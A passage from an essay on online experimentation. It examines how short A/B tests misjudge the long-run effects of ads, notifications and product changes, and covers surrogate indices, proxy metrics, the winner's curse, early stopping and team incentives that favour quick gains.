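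Following the same people over time gave a fairly close estimate of the effect on days listened (the experimental figure for comparable listeners was −2.1%) but overstated the effect on listening time by a factor of about three. Adjusting for more differences between listeners made the simple comparison less accurate. This is worrying because analysts normally expect such adjustments to improve accuracy, and without the experiment they couldn't have known that these had reduced it.

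Much of the error probably came from limits on how often Pandora could play the same ad to one person. Someone who listens all day uses up the ads available to them and then hears fewer per hour. Because heavy listening reduces the number of ads in this way, ads appear to drive people away more than they do. In the records, more ads even appeared to lead fewer people to subscribe, the opposite of the true effect.

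These methods exaggerated how much ads reduced listening time, while a short experiment would have understated it. A company that relied on its records might have played fewer ads than was most profitable, while a two-month test might have led it to play too many.

### Notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app within seconds, so it will often look good in a short test. But people may later start ignoring notifications or turn them off, and the company then loses a way to reach them even when it has something worth telling them. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) says that repetitive notifications can feel like spam and make people more likely to disable them. Facebook's software also estimates the chance that a user will turn off push notifications, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

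*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) points out that people rarely change their notification settings. This probably makes the problem harder to see in a short test, because few people will turn notifications off in any two weeks. But those who do may never turn them back on.

In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Facebook also says that sending fewer notifications made users more satisfied. If so, the change helped both the company and its users. However, Sigerson and colleagues are summarizing Facebook's own account, and they don't give the size of the initial fall or the later gain.

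Other tests make the result more believable. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram stopped choosing notifications by the predicted chance of a click, because many people who click would have opened the app anyway. Instagram instead estimated how much difference each notification would make. It sent substantially fewer of them, and engagement didn't fall. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports a test on real users of software that weighed the long-term effects of each notification before sending it. The best version sent fewer notifications, but people opened a larger share of them and the number of daily users rose. The number of people the company could still reach by notification didn't improve by a statistically significant amount, so the test doesn't establish that fewer people muted notifications.

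Pinterest, an app for saving and sharing images, had a different experience with badges, the small numbers on an app's icon that indicate something new. In an experiment lasting more than a year, badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, though the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In an account of the test quoted in the Japanese blog post *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024), a former Pinterest engineer adds that badges turned some people who would have been marginal or inactive into regular users.

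If Pinterest had projected the early result, it would have overestimated the benefit almost threefold but still made the right decision for its business. The benefit of badges may have lasted because they don't interrupt anyone, although comparing two tests at two companies can't establish that. It's also unclear whether the people who opened Pinterest more often were glad they did.

### Why these firms ran long tests

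Google repeatedly had to decide how many ads to show, so it was worth learning how users respond and building the answer into its launch criterion. Pandora, by contrast, had almost no data on how sensitive its listeners were to ads. Even so, its experiment seems to have needed determined backers. Goli and colleagues thank two people for getting it implemented and remark that decision-makers can be difficult to convince.

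Long tests also have drawbacks. Engineers have to keep several versions running, and some users miss out on a better product in the meantime. Small companies also have fewer users to test on, which makes their results less precise. With 350,000 listeners instead of 35 million, Pandora's margin of error would have been about ten times as large, and the company couldn't have confidently distinguished the effect of one more ad per hour from chance. So a company that doesn't run long tests isn't necessarily careless.

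Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought reversals were rare, and suspected that published work exaggerates how often they happen because reversals make better stories. Companies' incentives may also bias what gets published. Google and Facebook had good reason to publicize that showing fewer ads or sending fewer notifications was good for business, while a company that discovered it could profit from annoying its users indefinitely would probably keep quiet. The published cases therefore show that delayed costs exist, but not how common they are.

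Large companies have good reason to expect delayed harm from ads and notifications, and little excuse for not measuring it. This also applies to products that only recently started carrying ads, such as ChatGPT. Pandora's lightest ad schedule played about 23% fewer ads to 1% of its listeners, which reduced the total number of ads it played by roughly 0.2%. If a large company won't give up that much to find out whether it is driving users away, it probably has another reason for not measuring, such as managers who need results this quarter or several teams that share one notification channel and each bear only part of the harm.

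## How well a two-week test predicts the long run

Short tests misled companies about clickbait, ads and notifications, but most product changes are very different. Measuring how often short tests mislead requires comparing early and late results across many ordinary changes.

Experimenters who have made such comparisons have mostly found the results reassuring. Those results help explain why most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, who came from 15 platforms and four universities, thought effects rarely reversed sign.

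### The evidence against alarm

The most detailed figures come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of the company's personalization algorithms, covering 1,098 changed versions. They assumed Netflix would launch any version with a positive and statistically significant effect. Under that rule, decisions based on 14 days of data matched those based on 63 days about 95% of the time. The two-week data would never have led Netflix to launch a version whose effect was significantly negative at two months.

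Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find a test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Its experimenters thought many apparent trends were just chance. Even if a change does nothing, the first day's result has about a two-in-three chance of falling outside the margin of error that will apply after three weeks. As more data come in, the result drifts back toward zero, and the team may wrongly conclude that users are getting used to the change.

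Short tests also let a company try more ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that two-week tests would find 65% of the versions that look worth launching after two months, so Netflix would need about 53% more tests for the same gains. Cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many tests. The argument assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas to test and that their benefits add up, but it is a serious reason to accept some mistakes.

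### What 95% agreement means

Most of the versions Netflix tested had no clear effect, which makes it easy for two-week and long-run results to agree. The published rates imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 versions.

| | Launch at two months | Don't launch at two months |
|---|---|---|
| **Launch at two weeks** | 62 | 17 |
| **Don't launch at two weeks** | 34 | 887 |

The two-week rule is much more useful than never launching anything, even though never launching would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time. Of the versions the rule selected, 79% also qualified at two months, but it missed about a third of all the versions that qualified then. The 17 selected versions that didn't qualify at two months weren't clearly harmful, and some of the 34 missed versions may have qualified by luck.

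The two results also share data, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Suppose a change raises activity by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for the next seven weeks. The 63-day average is still about +0.07%, even though the change lowered activity for seven of the nine weeks.

Even two months may be too short to show the long-run effect. The effect of ads on listening at Pandora took more than a year to level off, and Facebook's filtering of notifications took about as long to show a benefit. Zhang and colleagues studied personalization algorithms, so their results may not apply to ads or prices.

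The changes that get long tests aren't a random sample, either. According to the workshop's participants, teams usually end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Teams are especially quick to stop changes that look bad. Microsoft's experimenters saw little value in extending a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Under that policy, YouTube might have stopped demoting tabloid-style videos before watch time recovered, and nobody would have discovered the reversal.

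Microsoft's search for reversals also counted only cases where both the early and the late result were statistically significant. For sessions per user, Bing's most important metric, running a test for longer barely reduced the margin of error. The search could therefore have missed some real reversals.

All these comparisons concern metrics that matter to the firm, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't reveal whether users were better off.

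### The right sign but the wrong size

A short test can lead to a bad decision even when it gets the direction of an effect right, because it can understate the effect's size. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, only about 28% of it will have appeared by day 14.

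Suppose a new ad format raises revenue per visit by 1% and has lowered visits by 0.3% by day 14. Total revenue is up by about 0.7%, so the team launches it. If visits follow this curve, they will eventually be 1.1% lower, and total revenue will be down by about 0.1%. The team made the wrong decision even though the test was right about the direction of both effects, because the drop in visits was still growing when the test ended.

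Short tests can undervalue good changes for the same reason. When YouTube made the recommendations on its home page more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the gain kept growing during a test that lasted more than four months.

Participants listed three kinds of change for which they thought reversals were more common:

- changes to how much a ranking formula rewards quality or relevance
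- heavy monetization in games, which raises revenue at first but drives players away
- some pricing changes, such as those at Airbnb, where the time between booking and stay can distort short tests.

A low overall rate of reversals is therefore not very reassuring to a team that works on ads or prices. Even if only 1% of changes reverse, a company that launches 2,000 a year would mistakenly launch about 20 that do, and these could include some that made the most money at first.

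### Predicting the long run with a surrogate index

A company can try to predict how a short-run gain will change over time instead of assuming that it will last. The usual method is a surrogate index, which combines several short-term metrics into a prediction of a long-term outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed it in *The Surrogate Index* (2025) for cases such as job training, where the results that matter take years to appear.

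A video app that wants to predict activity over six months could proceed as follows:

1. It takes records of past users and fits a model that predicts their active days over six months (*Y*) from their behavior in the first two weeks (*S*) and characteristics they had beforehand (*X*), such as age or past use.
2. It runs a new two-week test and uses the model to predict *Y* for every user in it.
3. It subtracts the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

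In symbols, the index for a user is

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

which means the average long-run outcome among past users with the same early behavior and characteristics. If the model is linear, the predicted effect of a change is just a weighted sum of its short-run effects:

predicted effect = *b*₁ × (effect on metric 1) + *b*₂ × (effect on metric 2) + …

Suppose, in the app's records, each extra active day in the first two weeks is associated with 5 more active days over six months, and each extra video watched is associated with 0.1 more. In the test, a new autoplay feature raises active days by 0.02 per user and videos watched by 3 per user. The index predicts a gain of 5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4 active days per user over six months.

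This prediction is correct only under three assumptions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the two groups don't differ systematically before the change, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know a user's early behavior and characteristics, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their long-run outcome. The third, comparability, is that early behavior predicts long-run outcomes in the new test just as it did in the old records.

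Surrogacy and comparability can't be checked with the data used to make the prediction, because the old records don't include the new feature and the new test doesn't yet have long-run outcomes. Athey and colleagues could check their prediction because they had nine years of data on a job training program in California. Six quarters of employment and earnings data were enough to predict the program's long-run effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of direct measurement.

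The long-run effects of product changes are often harder to predict because the changes are permanent. Autoplay still affects users in month five, in ways that may not show up in the first two weeks. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 196 tests at DoorDash, a food delivery company, using the first 20 days to predict day 55. If the assumptions held and the relationship were linear, the same formula should have described how both ordinary activity and treatment effects changed over time. The formulas that fit them differed far more than chance could explain.

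Hartog and colleagues propose predicting a test's long-run effect directly from its early effects, using only the past tests with the most similar early results. At DoorDash, this worked better than similar methods that predicted activity in each group. They didn't have data on individual users, so they couldn't compare their method with the surrogate index itself.

A company may not notice that its index is wrong. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested how well early signals predicted the effect on purchases, using public data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The index's estimate was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only about 7% of the time. A statistical check for this kind of error raised a warning in 11% of trials. The same check did detect a similar error in a dataset of 14 million users, so a large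 company has a better chance of finding the problem.

When some users joined early enough for their long-run outcomes to be known, Chen recommends using those outcomes to correct the predictions for everyone else. This is usually less precise than a surrogate index, and it relies on early and late joiners being similar, but it's safer because it doesn't require the early metrics to capture everything the change does.

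### The surrogate paradox

Sometimes an index even predicts the wrong direction for a long-run effect. In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a change improves a short-term metric that normally goes with better long-run results, but makes those results worse.

The autoplay feature could easily cause it. Suppose the extra activity adds the predicted 0.4 active days, but autoplay also annoys people, and they gradually lose interest and use the app on 0.8 fewer days. The true effect is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 active days. Surrogacy fails here because the annoyance affects the outcome without changing either short-term metric.

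The paradox can occur even without a side effect like this. Suppose that an extra click makes everyone use a news app more, but matters far more to some readers than to others. A redesign then has these effects on 100 readers:

| Readers | Change in clicks per reader | Active days gained per extra click | Change in active days per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 casual readers | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
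| 20 enthusiasts | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Average of all 100 | +1 | | −0.44 |

Clicks rise by an average of one per reader, and every click is valuable, but the app loses activity because the enthusiasts click less. An index based only on total clicks would not detect this loss, but one that accounted for past use could, by predicting outcomes for enthusiasts and other readers separately.

Combining several short-term metrics often predicts long-run results better than using one. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait ad that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. If past ads were informative, clicks on them predicted purchases well, so an index based on clicks alone will overrate the clickbait ad. Adding the time people spend on the seller's site should reduce the error, because visitors who feel tricked will probably leave quickly.

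### When a team starts aiming at the proxy

Goodhart's law applies to these predictions too. In the workshop's example of notifications sent every seven days, suppose that in past tests, each 1% rise in activity on day 7 came with a 0.8% rise on day 60. Those gains probably came from improvements such as better recommendations, which gave people a reason to return on both days.

The notifications raise activity on day 7 by 2%, so the relationship in the earlier data predicts a 1.6% gain on day 60. But the notifications go out on days 56 and 63, not day 60, so the actual gain that day could be zero, or negative if some people have muted the app by then. The earlier data were accurate, but they came from changes that affected activity in a different way.

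This can happen even if the team isn't cheating. If it tries 50 ideas and keeps those that most improve the day-7 metric, it will tend to select ideas that affect that metric specifically. Workshop participants generally agreed that an index works well only for the kind of change it was built on. An index built on notification tests could be very misleading for a ranking change, and it can become outdated even for notifications as teams try new things.

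### Why the simplest prediction is hard to beat

A team that cares about daily users in six months can look at daily users now. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate, meaning the short-run effect on the long-run metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Participants broadly agreed that more elaborate methods often fail to improve on it.

One reason is that the early reading already includes every effect the change has had on that metric so far, even if nobody measured the causes. If autoplay has annoyed enough people to keep them away by day 14, there will already be fewer daily users. The early reading may also be part of the final outcome, as at Netflix. It is also easy to explain, and managers want to know why a prediction moved and tend to distrust one they don't understand. However, participants mostly judged predictions by whether they led to the same decision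 as the long-run result, so an autosurrogate can meet this standard and still be quite wrong about the size of the effect.

Autosurrogates don't always work. A three-week test can't measure monthly active users, and most people book travel too rarely for a short test to record many bookings. Short-term revenue predicts long-term revenue poorly if the company can raise it now by making the product worse. Participants also warned against relying on autosurrogates for new products or radical redesigns.

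The long-run metric is often noisy as well. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* offers a formula for deciding when a different metric would be better:

proxy quality = *r* / √(1 + *N*/*V*).

Here *r* is the correlation between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true long-run effect, *N* is the amount of noise in the test, and *V* is how much the true effect on the proxy varies across changes.

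Suppose that clicks have *r* = 0.5 and *N*/*V* = 1, while return visits have *r* = 0.8 but *N*/*V* = 8.

| Proxy | Quality in this test | Quality with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Return visits | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Clicks are the better choice in the small test, but return visits are better in the large one. In 307 tests of a Google recommendation system, the best combination of metrics had a proxy quality of about 0.30. Under the paper's assumptions, this means the measured effect on the proxy and the true long-run effect would have the same sign only about 60% of the time. That is far below Netflix's 95%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 60% includes every test where the true effect was close to zero, while Netflix's figure counts two results as agreeing if neither justifies a launch.

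A team can also combine a proxy with the metric it cares about. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, Chou (2026) analyzed 15 Netflix tests in which clicks were the proxy and plays were the goal. About 60% of the tested versions had a significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. With 5 million users per group, the best mix gave the two metrics almost equal weight. With 25 million, it put about 90% of the weight on plays.

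Chou also found in simulations that a bigger test can make a bad proxy more dangerous. For example, a change might attract more clicks without leading anyone to play more. The rise in clicks might not stand out from the noise in a small test, but a large test will detect it, and a team that looks only at clicks will launch the change.

### Why past tests can make a proxy look better than it is

To choose a proxy, a company needs to know how closely a change's effect on the proxy tracks its effect on the long-run outcome. One way to estimate this is to gather old tests, plot each change's long-run effect against its short-run effect, and fit a line, but the line can slope upward even if none of the changes did anything.

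This happens because both effects are measured on the same users. Suppose that, by chance, a treatment group contains more enthusiasts than its control group. They click more in the first week and are more active six months later, so both measured effects are too high. If the control group gets more enthusiasts in another test, both are too low. Across hundreds of tests, these errors make the two measured effects rise and fall together, which looks like cause and effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly reshuffling users between the groups, so that there is no true effect. The relationship will still appear.

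The measured relationship is the sum of two parts:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* uses made-up data in which the true effects on the proxy and the long-term metric have a correlation of 0.2. The measurement errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The table shows the correlation a company would find, along with a case where the proxy tends to move in the wrong direction.

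| True correlation | Measured correlation | Measured correlation with ten times as many users per test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| −0.2 | 0.40 | −0.05 |

In the second row, the proxy looks fairly good even though it usually moves against the company's long-run interest. Clickbait could produce this pattern. People who click a lot may also buy a lot, but misleading headlines could increase clicks while reducing purchases.

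Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) show in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* that running more tests of the same size doesn't correct the bias, because each new test adds the same kind of error. They and the Google researchers estimate the shared error from differences between individual users and remove it. Another solution is to split the users in each test into two random halves and compare the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other. The halves contain different people, so their chance errors are unrelated. When Chou did this with the Netflix data on clicks and plays, the result barely changed, so the problem isn't always serious.

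Removing the error doesn't necessarily help a company pick the best proxy. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) compared 69 possible proxies using 262 tests at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. In simulations based on those tests, the uncorrected method ranked two proxies in the right order 82% of the time. The most aggressive correction was right only 64% of the time, even though it used the exact size of the error. A milder method that corrected only for noise in the proxy was right 85% of the time.

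Provenzano explains this with two proxies, A and B. A's true covariance with the long-run metric is 1.0 and B's is 0.8, while the shared errors add 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The measured values are therefore 2.0 and 1.2, which puts the better proxy ahead by 0.8. Subtracting the errors gives the correct values but shrinks the gap to 0.2, while the uncertainty from the limited number of tests stays the same, so the company would need 16 times as many tests to rank the two as reliably.

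The shared error is useful at Zalando because it reflects how closely two metrics are correlated across customers, and the proxies most closely tied to customers' long-run value also tended to respond to changes in the same way as that value. At a company with a clickbait problem, the opposite might be true, and leaving the error in could favor the worst proxies. Provenzano recommends that companies use split halves to find out which situation they are in. The evidence so far comes mainly from simulations of one retailer's tests. In the real tests, the methods ranked in nearly the same order, but no method's result differed from the uncorrected method's by a statistically significant amount.

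Many companies have too few long tests to use these methods. To estimate an index from experiments alone, a company generally needs at least as many long tests as the index has metrics, and far more for a precise estimate. A team with ten metrics and six long tests would have to rely on historical records of users or on an early reading of the long-run metric itself.

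## How launch rules and team targets favor quick gains

A company with a sensible proxy metric still has to decide which changes to launch and how much credit to give the teams behind them. The usual ways of making these decisions favor changes that look good early, even when nobody means to sacrifice long-term results.

### From an idea to the half-year review

The programmer Kent Beck, in *My Fitbit Buzzed and I Understood Enshittification*, describes a watch that began buzzing during his walks to tell him he seemed to be exercising. He guesses that a product manager at Fitbit had built software to detect exercise and needed to prove that it worked. A notification would give people something to respond to, and the manager could count the responses. If users complained, the manager would add an off switch but leave the notification on by default, since most people wouldn't find the setting.

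Suppose a fitness company asks its exercise team to raise recorded workouts by 5% between January and June. The team tests a notification like Beck's for two weeks, and recorded workouts rise by 1.5%.

| Stage | What the company counts | What it misses | Who gets credit or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas (January) | Expected gain in workouts by June | Benefits and costs after June | Nobody yet |
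| Test (February) | Workouts, up 1.5% | People who will mute the watch in April | The team has a promising result |
| Launch (March) | Whether the gain is statistically significant and no other metric has clearly fallen | Small or slow declines | The team has a launch |
| Review (June) | The sum of the team's measured gains | Luck in the test, and losses since March | The team gets credit for 1.5% |
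| The next year | Daily users of the whole product, slightly down | Which of hundreds of launches caused it | Nobody in particular |

The choice of ideas in January may matter most. A more accurate heart-rate sensor might keep customers for years, but it would do little to increase recorded workouts by June, so the team has a reason to put it off.

Participants in the workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues said that estimated effects are only one input to a launch decision, and that companies also weigh costs and benefits that the metrics don't capture. A manager could reject the notification for being annoying, but would be setting a personal judgment against a measured gain of 1.5% that the team needs to meet its target.

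*Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) reports a test of a new layout for display ads, in which the launch criterion was revenue per user after two weeks. Revenue rose by 2.2%, so a review that relied on the two-week result would have counted the layout as a success. However, users liked it less, more of them left, and revenue eventually fell.

### Why the biggest wins are partly luck

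A team that launches the changes with the largest measured gains tends to pick changes that were lucky in their tests. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each measured gain is the true effect plus some noise, and a change is more likely to pass the launch criterion when the noise is positive. The measured gains of launched changes are therefore too high on average, even if every test was fair.

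A standard correction shrinks each result toward the average for similar ideas:

expected true gain = *m* + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (measured gain − *m*).

Here *m* is the average true effect of such ideas, σ is the standard deviation of their true effects, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in the test. Suppose the average idea does nothing (*m* = 0) and σ and τ are both 0.5%. The fraction is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or one half, so the notification's measured gain of 1.5% implies an expected true gain of 0.75%. Ideas that really add 1.5% are rare, so the team more likely had a decent idea and a lucky test.

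The team may still have launched the right version. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found in simulations that picking the version with the best measured result was generally the best way to avoid choosing an inferior one. The exaggeration matters more when a manager weighs the gain against a loss. If the company expects muted watches to reduce recorded workouts by 1% in the long run, a gain of 1.5% seems to justify the launch, but a gain of 0.75% doesn't.

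It also distorts the half-year review. Suppose three teams each test 100 ideas of the kind just described and launch every change with a significantly positive result. The teams' tests differ only in size, and smaller tests are noisier.

| Noise in each test (τ) | Changes launched | Sum of measured gains | Sum of true gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 19 | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| 0.5% | 8 | 10.8% | 5.4% |
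| 1% | 4 | 9.6% | 1.9% |

The team with the noisiest tests reports nearly as much gain as the team in the middle row but delivers only about a third as much. If the company adds up measured gains, it will give the team with the noisiest tests far too much credit.

Something similar seems to happen at real companies. Kessler writes in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* that many firms judge product groups, and divide resources among them, by the estimated effects of the features they launch. When he applied the shrinkage formula to Amazon's tests from 2023, the total gain across 12 product groups fell by nearly 60%. The correction also changed the groups' ranking. One group's gains went from slightly larger than another's to only about half as large. These results are estimates that depend on a statistical model and on the simplifying assumption that every group followed the same launch rule.

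*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) checks the correction on 167 tests that Meta ran a second time on new users, using the first result of each test to predict the second. The simple formula reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the first result unadjusted, but it shrank some large gains that were real too much. A version that shrinks extreme results less reduced the error by 21%.

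Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb published a correction for summed wins in 2018. A holdout solves the problem more directly by measuring all the launched changes together. The company doesn't select the holdout's result for being high, so the winner's curse doesn't apply. Goetz-Weiss and Cai, in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments*, call holdouts the cleanest method, although their employer, Datadog, sells software for correcting summed wins without one. A holdout can also show whether the gains last. Shrinkage corrects a two-week result for luck, but a true gain of 0.75% in February may still disappear by the following winter.

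Companies can fool themselves in the same way when they use old tests to choose a launch rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a rule based on chance patterns in those tests can look good on them and then do badly on new ones.

### Stopping a test at a good moment

A team is even more likely to mistake luck for a real effect if it chooses when to end the test. If a change does nothing and the team checks the result once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of seeing a statistically significant effect. If it checks ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19%. Stopping early also leaves less time for a slow decline to appear.

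In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), Berman, Pekelis and colleagues looked for this behavior in 2,101 tests that companies ran on Optimizely, a service for testing changes to websites. In 2014, Optimizely's customers could check results at any time, and the dashboard labeled a version a winner once it passed a threshold. The researchers had daily data, so they could compare tests just below the threshold with tests just above it. About 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among these tests, stopping early raised the share of "significant" results that came from changes with no real effect from 33% to 40%.

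*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018), another version of the same paper, estimates that 57% of experimenters behaved this way, so the exact figure depends on the analysis. It suggests some misunderstood the statistics and others benefited from a positive result. For example, an advertising agency testing its own campaign wants to report that it worked, and an employee may want to look competent.

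*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, a later study of a different testing service, examined 2,270 tests by 242 firms and found almost no evidence that firms stopped tests as soon as results became significant. Widespread early stopping would have produced an unusual number of final results just past the significance threshold, but there was no such excess. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected even a modest amount of early stopping.

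The dashboard's design probably doesn't explain the difference. According to *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), an earlier version of the study, this service also encouraged people to react, by moving significant results to an "actionable" part of the screen. But most of its customers were trying to raise their conversion rate, typically the share of visitors who buy something, and a shop loses money if it misleads itself about sales. Berman and colleagues studied clicks anywhere on the page, Optimizely's default goal, which some experimenters may not have cared about. However, they could directly observe the decision to stop, while the later researchers had to infer it from final results.

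Early stopping therefore seems to be common in some places and rare in others. It is also easier to fix than the winner's curse, which affects even teams that run every test to its planned end. In 2015 Optimizely introduced statistical methods that remain valid however often people check the results.

*False Discovery in A/B Testing* estimates that 18% to 25% of statistically significant results at the usual 5% level are false positives, mainly because about 70% of the tested changes have no effect.

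### Ten teams and one notification channel

Even a team that knows how much harm a change will do may launch it if most of the harm falls on other teams. Suppose ten teams share an app's notification channel. Each can send a notification that adds 1 to its own metric but causes the firm a loss of 3 from departing users, measured in the same units. The loss is spread evenly, so each team loses 0.3.

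A team that sends the notification gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while the firm loses 3 − 1 = 2. All ten teams face the same choice:

| What the other nine teams do | Result for a team that sends | Result for a team that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends | +0.7 | 0 |
| Everybody sends | −2.0 | −2.7 |

Each team does better by sending, whatever the others do. When all ten send, each team ends up 2 worse off than if none had, and the firm loses 20. A team that holds back out of concern for users looks worse in the review than the other nine.

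Better measurement wouldn't solve this, because every team in the example already knows that a notification costs the firm 3. The result would change if the company charged each team the full 3, so that the team lost 2 on each notification it sent. Limiting the total number of notifications would also help, though teams would then compete for slots. The same problem arises with space on a home page and with the small delays each new feature adds to an app's loading time.

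The loss of 3 includes only harm to the firm. If a notification irritates people who keep using the app, that irritation doesn't appear in any team's result or the firm's.

### Losses too small to detect

Many companies use guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen even if it improves other metrics. In practice, a guardrail often blocks a change only if the decline is too large to be chance, so small declines that no single test would reveal can add up to a large loss over thousands of launches.

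Suppose an extra pop-up reduces return visits by 0.01%. Bing's experiment with worse search results needed 2.2 million people to detect a drop of about a third of one percent. The number of people a test needs grows with the inverse square of the effect. The pop-up's effect is about 33 times smaller, so measuring it equally well would take about 1,100 times as many people, or about 2.4 billion.

A launch rule based on short-term gains can keep tiny good and bad effects from canceling out, so that the damage adds up. Suppose that in one year, a company's teams try 1,000 real improvements that would each raise return visits by 0.01%, and 1,000 pop-ups and similar nudges that would each lower them by 0.01%. Nudges are better at producing quick clicks, so 30% of them pass the test, compared with 10% of the improvements. The company launches 300 nudges and 100 improvements, and return visits fall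 by 2%. After five such years, return visits are down by almost 10%, even though all 2,000 launches had good test results.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much companies lose this way. The experts who consider reversals rare were mostly thinking of effects large enough to observe, so their experience doesn't rule out this kind of loss. A holdout could detect the combined loss, since 2% is about six times the gap Bing's experiment found, but it wouldn't show the company which launches to undo.

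### Why prevention loses to visible wins

If an engineer at the fitness company fixes a fault that would have erased people's workout records in November, the records stay intact, but there is no gain to credit in the June review. The company could measure the benefit by leaving the fault in place for a random group of users, much as Facebook did when it removed its protections against clickbait. However, few companies would deliberately erase customers' records for a test.

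Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe how neglecting maintenance and improvement can lead to a "capability trap". An organization under pressure can get more done right away by spending less time on them, but its ability to do the work then gradually declines.

Suppose a team has ten engineers. Eight of them build one feature each per quarter, and two maintain the code. The manager moves those two onto features. Without maintenance, the code gets harder to work with, and everyone's productivity falls by 8% each quarter.

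| Quarter | Features with maintenance | Features without maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.2 |

At the half-year review, the team has produced 20% more than it otherwise would have, and the manager's decision looks excellent. Output falls below its old level in the fourth quarter, and in the seventh the team's total output falls below what it would have been without the decision.

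By then it is hard to go back, because returning two engineers to maintenance would immediately cut output by another fifth, and the benefits would come later. Repenning and Sterman add that because pushing people harder worked quickly the last time, managers often wrongly conclude that the staff are the problem and push again. Their research concerned industrial companies, and software may deteriorate at a different rate, but most engineers know the delay between cutting maintenance and seeing the damage.

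Daniel Levinthal and James March argue in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993) that organizations learn from experience, which shows nearby and immediate effects most clearly. Organizations therefore tend to overlook the distant future, effects on other parts of the organization, and failures. They also get better at what they already do, which makes unfamiliar approaches look worse.

A/B testing could strengthen this tendency, because it gives fast, precise feedback on small changes to an existing product. But a new kind of product may need several parts before it is useful. In *5 warning signs*, the investor Andrew Chen describes a product that needs features A, B and C to work. A team that builds and tests only A may get a bad result and give up, even though all three together would have succeeded.

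### The case for testing anyway

Companies that replaced tests with their managers' judgment would probably do worse. Berman and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the changes in their sample had no effect, and the people who proposed those changes presumably expected them to work. In the earlier example with noise of 0.5%, a company that launched all 100 ideas untested would gain nothing on average, because the bad ideas would cancel out the good ones. Testing them yields a true gain of 5.4%, half of what the team claims.

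In *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, Rembrand Koning, Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji (2022) studied about 35,000 young technology companies. Relatively few adopted A/B testing, but the performance of those that did improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use. They also developed more new products and dropped failing ideas sooner, which is evidence that testing does not restrict companies to small, safe changes.

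However, the startups weren't randomly assigned to adopt testing. A company might start testing because it has just hired better managers or is about to grow, and the study's statistical methods can't fully rule this out. The study's main measure of performance was page views, so some of the improvement could be the kind of engagement that an over-optimized product produces. The result supports testing as a way to find out what works, but it doesn't show which metric a company should use or how long its tests should run.

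Beck would rather companies adopt principles, such as never interrupting users unless they ask for it, and keep to them even when breaking them does better in a test. He doubts extra metrics would help. If a company stopped counting calls that people hang up on immediately, he expects employees would find another way to raise the number.

He is probably right that a determined team can get around most metrics. But a principle can also be wrong, and without a test the company may never find out. A strict ban on uninvited interruptions would block useful notifications along with annoying ones. Instagram's tests showed that it could send substantially fewer notifications without losing engagement. A team with a target to meet would have been unlikely to believe this without evidence.

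## Pay, careers and investor pressure inside firms

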